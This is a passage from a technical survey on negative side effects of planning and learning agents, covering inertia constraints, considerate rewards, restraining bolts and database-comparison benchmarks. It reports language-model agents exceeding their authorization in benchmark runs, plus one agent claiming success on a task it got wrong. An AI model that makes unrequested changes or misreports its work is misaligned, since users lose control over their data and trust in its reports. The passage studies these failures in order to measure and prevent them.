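| storage-a | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 0 (of 6) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 2) |
| storage-b | 8 / 5 | 4 / 2 / 0 (of 4) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 2) |
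| storage-c | 14 / 10 | 3 / 3 / 3 (of 7) | 2 / 0 / 0 (of 4) |

In the wildlife domain, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 propositions instead of 17, but all three animal goals stayed blocked. Every oily cell counts the same, so the planner does not prioritize cleaning the cells that the animals need. The goal-preserving plan left only one goal blocked. In floortile-a, cutting the changes from 6 to 2 blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had not blocked. This can easily happen in this domain because robots cannot stand on painted tiles, so one badly placed change may cut another robot off.

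Fluent-preserving and goal-preserving plans blocked different numbers of goals only in these two problems. In seven of the ten, even the ordinary plan blocked no goals. Differences were more common for policies, with the policy-preserving plan defeating fewer policies than the fluent-preserving one in eight problems. Overall, ordinary plans defeated 40 of the 52 policies, fluent-preserving plans 33 and policy-preserving plans 11.

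A goal-preserving plan could not have scored worse in this comparison, because the planner optimized the same list of goals that was used to score it. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the lists by hand and chose domains in which agents can get in each other's way. The results therefore can't show how often counting changes would fail in a real house, or whether anyone would list the right goals there. They do show by example that a plan with fewer changes can block more goals. The researchers themselves find it difficult to draw conclusions about the quality of the plans, and say that the modest benefit of fluent preservation to other agents "may be anecdotal".

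### Planning time and the stated limits

Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem. On the ten problems in the table, planning took 6 to 20 seconds for fluent preservation, 5 to 10 for policy preservation and 14 to 97 for goal preservation. Translating the problem took up to 18 seconds more.

Klassen and colleagues also ran storage-c with one irrelevant duplicate of every object except the hoists, and then with two. The side effects stayed the same and ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but the other times grew quickly:

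| Version of storage-c | Fluent-preserving: translation + planning | Goal-preserving: translation + planning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 + 7.0 s | 0.9 + 16.2 s |
| One duplicate of each object | 10.2 + 44.0 s | 10.1 + 21.0 s |
| Two duplicates of each object | 49.8 + 163.5 s | 48.5 + 53.7 s |

The translation program writes out every action for every combination of objects before it starts, which a better implementation might avoid. The growth is still a drawback, because these methods are meant for models that describe many things irrelevant to the task. The two columns also come from different planners, because goal preservation needs conditional effects, which the other planner could not handle.

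The method covers only the next goal that somebody pursues, not a sequence of goals. It assumes that nobody else acts while the agent does, and Klassen and colleagues add that it ignores the effects other agents may have on each other. It also needs a vocabulary that can describe the harm. Like a reachability clause, the definition of a goal side effect leaves out the effort needed to reach a goal, although the researchers suggest a variant that includes it. They also warn that a robot working to preserve the listed goals might disrupt its surroundings further and block goals that nobody listed.

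### Learning to leave things usable for others

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, bring the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent receives an extra reward when it finishes, in proportion to how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves. Let $V(s')$ be the total reward that another agent can expect from state $s'$, and $P(V)$ the probability that $V$ is the right function. If $s'$ ends the task, the reward is

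$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

and otherwise it is only the first term. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called caring coefficients. Without discounting, the simplest version of the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is the special case in which every $V$ describes the acting agent itself.

Four small kitchen tasks show why it matters whose abilities the reward covers. Each entry gives the robot's extra steps, then the next person's.

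| What the robot's reward covers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| Also the next task, as if the robot had to do it | 1, 0 | 1, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Also the next task, as the next person would do it | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the robot has to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In the peanut task, a robot that plans only for its own future wipes down the kitchen, but the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected. In the salt task, a tall robot puts the salt on a shelf that is convenient for itself. In the cookie task, the reward also encourages the robot to help, and it switches on the oven for the next person.

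A designer who wants the robot only to avoid harm can replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, its value in the initial state. In another experiment, six agents take turns playing with a doll. The original reward makes the first agent leave the doll near most of the others. With the replacement, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, without any rule about change, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the others.

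An earlier version, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), includes a case in which two agents work at the same time and share one key. A selfish agent scores −24 and keeps the key, which leaves the other with −123. Returning the key lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's by 90, so the agent returns it when $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which moves eight points from itself to the other without changing the total.

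The method requires a realistic distribution over other agents' values, which Alamdari and colleagues don't attempt to supply. Different agents' rewards may also not be on comparable scales. The extra reward can give the agent an incentive never to finish, since it receives the penalty for harming others only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step carries a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and the agent has a policy that is certain to finish.

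*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the reward to people who cannot see everything the robot does. In one experiment, the robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards to cook a meal. It could save time by putting everything back in one cupboard, but the next person expects to find each item where it was. With the extended reward, the robot takes four more steps to return all the items to their places. In a variant where the person checks only one cupboard, a robot without the extra reward leaves them unable to finish their task. In another experiment, the robot walks around a "wet floor" sign instead of knocking it over, because someone who doesn't see the sign may slip. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand.

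*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the approach as a way to respect people with different values and reports no new experiments. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses harm that arises only when several agents act at once. A supervising process penalizes the harmful combination of actions and divides the penalty among the agents so that each can plan separately.

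### Comparing a database before and after

In 2022 Klassen and colleagues called for safety benchmarks for planning, because standard benchmarks assume that each goal specifies everything people want. Researchers have since built such tests for agents that run on language models. These agents work on database records, which a program can compare exactly.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) sets 224 tasks in sandboxed copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document, read the properly filed copy, and tag it if it mentions Argentina. The test program saves the database before and after the run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task has a set of expected changes, which specifies the table, the kind of change, the required field values and the number of records. The test program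 ignores changes to certain fields, such as timestamps. If any other change matches none of the expected ones, the agent scores zero for the task, however much of the work it did.

This is close to a restoration clause for everything outside an exemption set, but the exemptions are narrower. A constraint that exempts `door_open` lets the door end up open or closed, whereas an agent that deletes two events still fails if the expected change is "one deleted event with this title".

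Nine models passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the tasks when they had no documentation for the services. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The pass rate also does not measure side effects alone, because a model can fail a task by leaving work unfinished or by making an unrequested change.

AppWorld, an older benchmark, simulates nine everyday applications, including email, shopping and payments. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks and checks the final database against assertions that people wrote for each task. An unrequested change therefore causes a failure only if an assertion covers it. On the leaderboard on Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, the highest pass rate is 73%, for Qwen3-14B, and GPT-4o reaches 47%, though both models are old.

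Other tests differ in how strictly they treat unexpected changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database in each of 507 business cases with a correct one prepared in advance, which exposes a duplicate ticket or an unintended change to someone's insurance cover. The agent may take any path but must reach that final state. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses a language model to judge the agent's changes against a human expert's, and accepts different changes that achieve the right outcome, though the verdict then depends on the model. *ClawsBench* (2026) gives partial credit and deducts points for unsafe behaviour. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) observes that benchmarks for coding agents still often check only whether the agent resolved the issue, and leave the risk of collateral damage under-specified.

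Checking the database also catches errors that don't appear in an agent's own report. In an example from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent has to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The agent reports success and everything looks right to the user, but it has stored a value of the wrong type. Only a type-sensitive check of the final database finds the error.

These checks examine only the end state and don't evaluate temporal formulas. An agent that makes a private calendar public and then private again passes because the end state shows no difference, but it would violate an inertia clause. Reading a confidential file may also leave no difference. To test inertia, the program would have to record a trace by saving the database after every call. Even restoration can be hard to recognize. If an agent deletes a record and recreates it under a new key, the method of Pysklo and colleagues lists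 a deletion and an addition.

The comparison also fails if the test program alters the database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a grading function that resets the database, replays the correct solution to compute the expected result, and then leaves that solution's changes in place. A run that failed only because of its database state will therefore pass if it is scored a second time. The paper recommends scoring every run twice during software testing, and checking after the session that the database is still as the agent left it.

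## Side effects in variables that no proposition describes

A test program can list every change that an agent makes to a database because the software defines all the tables and fields in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that could change in a house. No proposition in the robot's vocabulary describes scratches on the floor, and a short proof shows that none of the constraints so far can prevent them.

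### Runs with the same labels

Suppose a strip of carpet covers one side of the passage beyond the back door. The robot's wheels scratch the bare boards but do no damage on the carpet. A run over the carpet and a run over the boards both take nine steps, and their labels are the same at every step, because no proposition describes the floor or which side of the passage the robot is on.

Let $\sigma = s_0 \dots s_n$ and $\tau = t_0 \dots t_n$ be any two runs with $L(s_i) = L(t_i)$ for every $i$. Then for every LTL formula $\varphi$ over the vocabulary and every position $i$,

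$$\sigma, i \models \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \tau, i \models \varphi$$

The proof is by induction on the structure of $\varphi$:

- A proposition $p$ is true at position $i$ of $\sigma$ if $p \in L(s_i)$. Since $L(s_i) = L(t_i)$, it has the same value in $\tau$.
- The value of a negation or conjunction depends only on the values of its parts, which agree by the induction hypothesis.
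- The runs have the same length, so they have next steps at the same positions. $\varphi$ has the same value there in both runs, so $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ does too.
- The value of $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ depends only on where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are true, and they are true at the same positions in both runs.

The remaining operators are abbreviations of these. At $i = 0$ the result says that every formula accepts both runs or rejects both.

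Inertia and restoration clauses are formulas, so they cannot favour the run that spares the carpet. Minimal change instead compares runs by their change sets, but $L(s_0) \triangle L(s_n)$ is the same for both runs, so if one is minimal, the other is too.

If driving on the carpet took an extra step, its trace would repeat a label, but this would not change whether an inertia or restoration clause is satisfied. An inertia clause depends only on whether a proposition ever changes, and a restoration clause only on its first and last values. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would still choose the boards, because that plan is shorter.

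Conversely, if two runs of equal length have different traces, some formula separates them. The traces must differ on some proposition $p$ at some position $i$, so $p$ preceded by $i$ next operators is true of only one run. Adding the proposition `floor_scratched` would therefore be enough to let a formula protect the floor. But $n$ propositions allow only $2^n$ labels, which is 128 for the robot, and a house has far more states than that, so some different states will always share a label. Nothing in the logic determines whether the difference between those states matters to anyone.

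### States with the same possible futures

A reachability clause can sometimes detect damage that no proposition describes. Suppose the robot bends a hinge, so that the back door can no longer close. The vocabulary has no proposition for the hinge, and the labels are the same as in a run where the hinge survives. But if the model's states include the hinge, `EF ¬door_open` is false after the first run and true after the second, because the damage affects which labels can follow.

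The limit for branching-time formulas therefore needs a stronger condition than equal labels. A relation $B$ between states is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates $s$ to $t$:

- $L(s) = L(t)$
- for every successor $s'$ of $s$, there is a successor $t'$ of $t$ such that $B$ relates $s'$ to $t'$
- for every successor $t'$ of $t$, there is a successor $s'$ of $s$ such that $B$ relates $s'$ to $t'$

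Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL and CTL* formulas. Suppose $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar, and take any path from $s$. The second condition lets us build a path from $t$ one step at a time, so that the states at each position are bisimilar and have the same label. If the path from $s$ reaches a state where $p$ is true, so does the path from $t$. `EF p` is therefore true at $t$ if it is true at $s$, and the third condition gives the converse. For other formulas, the proof repeats the induction above along the two matched paths, treating any smaller quantified formula as a proposition.

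Let $B$ relate each state of the house to itself and to every state that differs from it only in scratches. If scratches don't affect what the robot or anyone else can do, $B$ is a bisimulation. The run on the carpet and the run on the boards then pass through bisimilar states at every step, so each reachability clause, including `AG EF ι`, holds on both runs or on neither. If the scratches were deep enough to trap the robot's wheels, the states would not be bisimilar, and a clause could hold in one and fail in the other.

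Relative reachability compares states rather than labels. It would penalize the scratches if the model's states included them, because the robot could no longer reach any state with an unscratched floor. If the model omits the floor, relative reachability misses the damage too.

### How protecting the vase can increase the damage

An incomplete constraint protects something, but it can also push the robot towards damage that nobody has described. Suppose the vase is worth 50 and the floor 200, and there is no carpet in the passage.

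| Specification | What the robot does | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| `F delivered` | Takes the short route and breaks the vase | 50 |
| `F delivered ∧ G vase_intact` | Takes the long route and scratches the floor | 200 |
| `F delivered ∧ G vase_intact ∧ G ¬door_open` | Leaves the cup in the kitchen | 0 |

Protecting the vase quadruples the damage to the floor. Adding a clause for the door then prevents all of this damage, although the clause has nothing to do with the floor. It also prevents the cup from being delivered.

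The example assumes that only two routes exist, that the robot takes the shortest route the specification allows, and that each route always does its damage. It also ignores the five extra steps and the open door. If the long route scratched the floor with probability $q$, the expected damage would be $200q$, and protecting the vase would still be a mistake when $q$ exceeds 1/4.

The example is biased against the constraint because it puts all the undescribed damage on the longer route. If such damage were equally likely on both routes, protecting the vase would save 50 on average. But a detour usually gives the robot more opportunities to do harm. If every step carries an expected undescribed loss of $u$, the longer route adds $5u$, and the constraint is worthwhile only if $u$ is below 10. A designer who hasn't thought of the floor has little basis for estimating $u$.

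Minimal change can make this worse by favouring undescribed changes over described ones. Suppose a robot has to wipe spilled coffee off the floor and can use either a towel or the curtain. If the vocabulary contains `towel_clean` but nothing about the curtain, using the towel adds a proposition to the change set and using the curtain doesn't, so the robot uses the curtain.

### Propositions that divide the world badly

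Even if the vocabulary covers everything that matters, the result can depend on how it divides the facts. When the robot had enough battery for only ten steps, counting changes sent it across the hall and back, because breaking the vase changed just one proposition. If a designer replaced `vase_intact` with one proposition for each part of the vase, and all of them became false when it broke, the break would count as several changes, since the entries in the table are sizes of change sets.

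| Run | One proposition for the vase | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the hall and back | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Across the hall, then stay | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Through the passage, door left open | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Through the passage, door closed again | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With two propositions there is a tie, and with three or more the robot spares the vase, even though neither the vase nor its value has changed. Weights could correct the count, but somebody would have to choose them.

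Comparing change sets by inclusion avoids this problem, because propositions that always change together enter and leave the sets together. It is still sensitive to other choices. Suppose two lamps are off and the task is to switch on the one in the hall. With the propositions `hall_on` and `study_on`, switching on only the hall lamp gives the minimal change set {`hall_on`}, and switching on both gives {`hall_on`, `study_on`}.

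We can replace `study_on` with `lamps_match`, which is true if both lamps are on or both are off, and still distinguish the same four states. But switching on only the hall lamp now changes both propositions, while switching on both lamps changes only `hall_on`, so the robot has to switch on the study lamp as well. A restoration clause for `lamps_match` would require the same thing. Winslett's concession that the results depend on the language therefore applies even when two languages can express the same facts.

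A proposition can also be too coarse. `room_tidy` may be true whenever ten books stand on a shelf, in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders, so the robot can rearrange them all without changing the label. If the room is untidy to begin with, the proposition does not protect against further mess, because it stays false.

*Metatheory of actions* (Herzig and Varzinczak, 2018) gives an example of a rule that links a coarse proposition to finer ones: an email is saved if and only if it is in mailbox 1 or mailbox 2. If a message is in mailbox 1 and the agent has to clear that mailbox, the agent can move the message to mailbox 2 or delete it.

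| Vocabulary | Changes if the agent moves it | Changes if the agent deletes it | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mbox1`, `mbox2` | `mbox1`, `mbox2` | `mbox1` | Deleting |
| `mbox1`, `mbox2`, `saved` | `mbox1`, `mbox2` | `mbox1`, `saved` | Both |
| `mbox1`, `saved` | `mbox1` | `mbox1`, `saved` | Moving |

The coarse proposition `saved` helps here because it captures what the owner probably cares about. With only the two mailbox propositions, an agent that minimizes change by either measure deletes the message. With the third vocabulary, the agent keeps the message, but it would also be allowed to move messages from mailbox 2 to any place that counts as saved. Either adding or omitting detail can therefore make the outcome worse.

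### Larger and learned vocabularies

The most direct remedy is to describe more of the world. People who build a planning model by hand tend to include little beyond what the task needs. In their position paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model learned from data could have a very large vocabulary, with propositions for things that the person setting the goal never considered. If `floor_scratched` were among them, a planner could try to keep it false even if nobody had mentioned the floor. The argument is strong because the two traces would then differ, and every device described so far could use that difference.

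A learning algorithm that builds its propositions from images could keep only the distinctions that help it predict whether goals succeed. Klassen and colleagues therefore want model learners to capture more of an action's effects than those relevant to a particular objective, and warn that safety methods will otherwise be inadequate. They also suggest monitoring for side effects while the robot carries out its plan. A monitor could catch scratches that the planner's model failed to predict, but only if the monitor can represent scratches.

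Learned propositions can also mislead the people who use them. A designer may not know how small an object has to be before the model classifies it as `small`, and could write a constraint that protects the wrong things. Even with the right proposition, the model may wrongly predict that the wheels leave the floor unharmed.

A large vocabulary also creates problems for the planner. A frame conjunction over thousands of propositions forbids thousands of changes, most of them trivial, and counting changes gives more weight to whatever is modeled in detail. Irrelevant objects can make planning much slower, as in the storage experiment described earlier.

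Recent work on temporal constraints often leaves finding propositions to other techniques. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, train agents to follow norms in Pac-Man. They assume a labelling function, which they concede would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels from images. That would help with vases and doors, but less with scratches, which are not clearly objects. Someone also still has to decide what the detector should detect.

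### Asking which features may change

The user may know which changes are acceptable even if the designer doesn't. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a state into three groups: free features, which the agent may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. In effect, the agent obeys a frame conjunction whose exemption set is the free features, and a feature joins that set when the user permits the agent to change it.

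Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones matter. It plans as if it could change all the unknown features, and notes which ones the best plan changes. It then locks some of these, plans again, and adds any new features that the next plan changes, repeating this until no new ones appear. In the main example, an agent has to reach a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes, so these four features are relevant. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best plan would change them, whatever the user permitted. The algorithm can skip 11 of the 16 possible combinations of locked features.

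If the agent may ask only once, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's regret is how much worse the agent's plan is than if it had asked the best alternative question, and the maximum is over all possibilities for what the user permits. In 1,500 simulations on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when the agent could ask about only a few of many relevant features.

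A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers agents that start without any safe plan. The agent asks about as few features as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

The cup-carrying robot could apply this method correctly and still scratch the floor. Suppose its position and the cup are free, and the vase and the door are unknown. If it may change anything, it takes the short route, so the vase is relevant. If the vase is locked, it takes the long route, so the door is relevant. The robot asks about both, and the resident says it may open the door but must not break the vase. Both answers are correct, but the robot still scratches the floor as it drives down the passage. It could not have asked about the floor, because the method assumes that every relevant feature is already part of the state.

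Showing the resident whole plans instead of features might avoid this. Klassen and colleagues discuss an earlier method that generates a varied set of plans and lets the user choose. A resident who sees "through the back passage" on the list may remember the soft boards, even though the robot's model cannot represent them. But choosing among plans takes more effort than answering a question about a door, and it works only if the resident thinks of the floor in time.

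### Learning from feedback and labelled runs

The robot could also learn from feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include this effect. The agent collects feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and replans. It still prioritizes its task, but may accept a somewhat worse result, up to a limit called the slack, to reduce the penalty.

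If the agent's state includes its position, it can learn that pushing the box over certain squares is bad without representing why, so it doesn't need a proposition for dirt. The robot could learn to keep to the carpet in the same way if it can tell which side of the passage it is on. This is an advantage over a formula that uses only the seven propositions. But Saisubramanian and colleagues require a state representation "sufficiently rich to learn about" the side effects. If the robot's state features are the same on the carpet and on the boards, any penalty computed from them is the same too.

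Feedback also takes people's time. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both the states it asks about and the form of the answer. The person might approve an action, correct it, rank two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or look at something while the robot tracks their gaze. Some forms reveal more than others. In one example, a plain "no" doesn't distinguish breaking a vase on a carpet, which is a mild side effect, from breaking it on a hard floor, which is a severe one. The robot groups similar states, asks more often where its predictions have been wrong, and weighs how informative each form of feedback has been against the time it takes and the chance of getting an answer.

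The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, but a person may notice a scratch made in a dark passage late or not at all. The robot initially assumes that all its actions are safe, and a person who approves the drive without noticing the scratch confirms that false assumption.

Some side effects depend on a whole run rather than a single action. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) train a neural network on runs with labels such as "no side effect", "mild" and "severe". They then train the agent to do its task while keeping the predicted frequency of side effects below a limit. In one experiment, an agent heats several rooms to between 20 and 23.5°C without knowing that one of them is a server room. The server room may exceed 21°C for one time step, but not for two in a row.

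With a proposition `hot` for a server room above 21°C, this requirement is the formula `G(hot → WX ¬hot)`. A designer who knew about the servers could easily have written it. Low and colleagues argue that temporal logic is unsuitable for side effects because the designer has to specify the criteria in advance. Their agent learned the pattern from examples, and most training runs produced a policy that met the target of no side effects in 95% of runs. An agent trained only on the task always violated the constraint.

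The network needed close to 200,000 labelled runs to reach about 99% accuracy. In a simulation with a known rule, a program can produce the labels, but few residents would judge 200,000 deliveries, and the examples have to include many cases of damage. The room's temperature was also already part of the agent's state, and the designer just didn't know that it mattered. The network's input is limited to the agent's states and actions, so it can't detect a scratch that doesn't affect them.

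Agents can also learn norms by watching others. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes an algorithm that works with existing norm-mining methods to extract norms and possible exceptions from observations. A robot might learn this way that people avoid the back passage when wearing outdoor shoes, as long as its observations record their footwear.

People can also change the house instead of teaching the robot. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) observe that learning from feedback often takes a lot of resources and is sensitive to how the agent represents its state. They have a person make small changes to the environment that reduce the harm without preventing the task. For example, a resident could lay carpet across the full width of the passage. Neither run would then scratch anything,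 so the robot would need no new propositions, features or training, and the proof about labels would not matter. Someone must first know about the problem and be free to change the environment.

### Giving the constraint its own sensors

The people who care about the floor may not be the people who build the robot, and their systems may describe the world differently. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its title from a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do. The paper's bolt has its own sensors and propositions, separate from the agent's features, and a set of temporal formulas with rewards attached. It runs an automaton for each formula and passes the agent only the automaton's current state and any reward, not the propositions.

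One of their agents serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can locate people and items but can't identify anyone or remember who has had what, so without the bolt it learns to bring one item to whoever is nearest. The bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items received, and its formula requires exactly one drink and one snack for each person and no alcohol for minors. In a simulation with two guests, the agent learned to comply in about a minute.

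To protect the floor, a designer could attach a bolt with a camera aimed at the robot's wheels and a proposition `scratching`. The bolt's automaton moves from "clean" to "scratched" as soon as `scratching` is true, and the robot gets an extra reward if the automaton ends in "clean". During training, the robot drives on both sides of the passage, loses the extra reward on one side, and learns to use the other. The robot's own features don't have to change or represent scratches, and the same bolt would work on a different robot.

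The robot's features still have to distinguish the two sides. Otherwise, the robot can learn of a scratch from the automaton's state only after making it. The proof that ordinary learning methods suffice has a related weakness, because it assumes that what happens next doesn't depend on the bolt's current propositions once the robot's features and the automaton's state are known. This assumption fails if, for example, fresh wax determines whether the boards will scratch and only the bolt's camera can detect wax.

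De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent obeys the formulas during or after training. The robot has to cause some scratches to learn from them, so they train it in simulation and assume that the simulator models everything relevant, which here includes scratches on the floor. A safety specialist can use the restraining bolt to add a missing proposition without redesigning the robot, but still has to think of that proposition.

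Later versions improve the rewards but give up some of this separation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), write formulas for violations and attach punishments to them, because an agent that earns rewards for compliance may prolong its run to collect more. Their automata also reset after a violation, so a second scratch brings the same punishment as the first. With the original bolt, a robot that has already lost its reward for a clean run has no further reason to protect the floor. However, their definition requires the bolt and the model of the agent's environment to share a labelling function, so the bolt cannot punish a scratch if that function omits the floor.

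## Changes that the task needs or that others cause

A constraint on change can forbid changes that ought to happen, even if the vocabulary describes everything of value. For example, a cup has to leave the kitchen before anyone can use it in the study, and a flatmate may open a door for reasons unrelated to the robot.

### Why no delivery satisfies the frame conjunction

The frame conjunction for `F delivered` allows only `delivered` to change. The formula is satisfiable on its own, so a satisfiability checker that works on it alone reports no problem. One satisfying trace repeats the robot's initial label and then adds `delivered`, which puts the cup in the kitchen and the study at once. Once the designer adds the axioms for the robot's actions, no trace satisfies the result, because every delivery also changes `holding`, `at_kitchen`, `at_study`, `cup_in_kitchen` and, depending on the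 route, either `vase_intact` or `door_open`.

The designer therefore has to relax the clauses for the first four propositions and for at least one of the last two. For most of them a restoration clause is enough. The robot can let go of the cup, drive back to the kitchen and close the door on the way, so `holding`, `at_kitchen`, `at_study` and `door_open` all return to their initial values. `cup_in_kitchen` can't. The goal `F(Last ∧ delivered)` requires the cup to be in the study at the end, so the only remedy is to exempt `cup_in_kitchen` altogether. If the vase keeps its strict clause, the specification becomes

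$$\mathsf{F}\big(Last \wedge delivered \wedge \neg holding \wedge at\_kitchen \wedge \neg at\_study \wedge \neg door\_open\big) \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}\,vase\_intact$$

The sixteen-step run through the passage and back satisfies it. If the robot is supposed to stay in the study, the designer also has to exempt `at_kitchen` and `at_study`.

### Choosing what to exempt

Whoever wrote that formula already knew what an errand changes. A designer who doesn't know may exempt propositions one at a time until the planner finds a plan. Suppose somebody has stacked boxes in the passage on the day of the test, and the planner fails until the designer exempts `vase_intact`. A week later the boxes are gone, but the exemption is still there, so the robot takes the short route across the hall and breaks the vase.

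A stricter rule exempts only changes that the goal implies, as the exception in `restore` does. With an axiom linking the cup's two locations, the rule would exempt `cup_in_kitchen` and still protect the door and the vase. This is a good default, but it doesn't exempt anything that the robot changes only on the way to the goal.

Recent tests of language-model agents use exemption sets that people write separately for each task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines the collateral damage of a run $\tau$ as

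$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{explicit} \cup A_{implicit})$$

where $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{explicit}$ the set that the user authorized, and $A_{implicit}$ a small set of bookkeeping changes. Each entry records the tool, the action, the object, the fields changed and whether outsiders can see the result. Permission to move one meeting in a weekly series is therefore not permission to cancel the series, a distinction that an exemption for a single proposition such as `calendar_unchanged` could not make. Eleven models, all several releases old by now, exceeded their authorization in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was about 21% to 22% where the target was linked to other objects, as in a recurring series or a customer email with a matching support ticket, and 9% to 11% elsewhere. The paper calls its boundaries an auditable default, not a universally correct one.

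A program could instead compute the exemptions from the runs that complete the task. It could exempt only what every successful run changes, or anything that at least one successful run changes.

| Rule, applied to strict inertia clauses | Exempt propositions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in every successful run | `delivered`, `holding`, `at_kitchen`, `at_study`, `cup_in_kitchen` | The task is still impossible |
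| Changed in some successful run | All seven | The robot may break the vase |

The narrow rule fails because the task requires the door or the vase to change, but not either one in particular. The wide rule exempts the vase because breaking it is one way to complete the task.

Chen and colleagues use the narrow kind of necessity test to decide which outcomes their coding benchmark counts as unintended. An outcome counts only if a careful, competent agent could complete the task without it. On its own, this condition would count both opening the door and breaking the vase, since a robot could avoid either. Chen and colleagues also require that the outcome violate a normal expectation about safety or context, and they excuse harmless choices within the agent's authority. For example, making a script executable may be part of a request, but making it writable by every user is excessive. With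 these extra conditions, breaking the vase would still count as unintended but opening the door would not, though this result depends on a person judging what is normal.

### Inertia as a cost

The designer can also exempt no propositions and penalize the robot for each change. Suppose delivery adds 20 to the robot's score, each step subtracts 1, and each proposition in the change set subtracts $\omega$. The last column shows the same runs with no penalty for changing `delivered` and `cup_in_kitchen`.

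| Run | Value, nothing exempt | Value, two propositions exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Across the hall, then stay | 16 − 5ω | 16 − 3ω |
| Across the hall and back | 14 − 3ω | 14 − ω |
| Through the passage, door left open | 11 − 5ω | 11 − 3ω |
| Through the passage, door closed again | 10 − 4ω | 10 − 2ω |
| Through the passage and back, door closed again | 4 − 2ω | 4 |

With nothing exempt, no value of $\omega$ both saves the vase and gets the cup delivered. Up to about 4.7, the robot crosses the hall. Above that, it stays in the kitchen, because the steps and changes on every delivery run then outweigh the value of the delivery. The passage run is the best choice at some weight only if delivery is worth more than 36. With the two exemptions, any $\omega$ above 10 works. Soft costs therefore do not replace exemptions. Adjusting the weight during use, as Overman and Bayati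 propose, could not help in the middle column, because no weight there achieves both.

Penalizing changes to the vase more heavily than other changes would help, but someone would have to single out the vase. Krakovna and colleagues also relied on extra information to set the weight in their 2018 experiments. They tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure that reflects the designer's true preferences. A designer who could write down that measure for a real house would not need the penalty. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task, which requires no such measure. Under that rule, $\omega$ is about 4.7 for the middle column, and the robot breaks the vase and drives home.

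### Eggs for an omelette

Some tasks use up things that cannot be restored. Weld and Etzioni's example is the eggs in an omelette. A constraint on such a task should let the agent use what it needs but no more.

Suppose the kitchen has twelve eggs, each with its own proposition, and the robot has to make a three-egg omelette. Every successful run breaks three eggs, but no particular egg breaks in all of them. The narrow rule therefore exempts no eggs, which makes the task impossible. The wide rule exempts all twelve, so the robot may break every egg. There are 220 smallest exemption sets that allow the omelette, one for each choice of three eggs.

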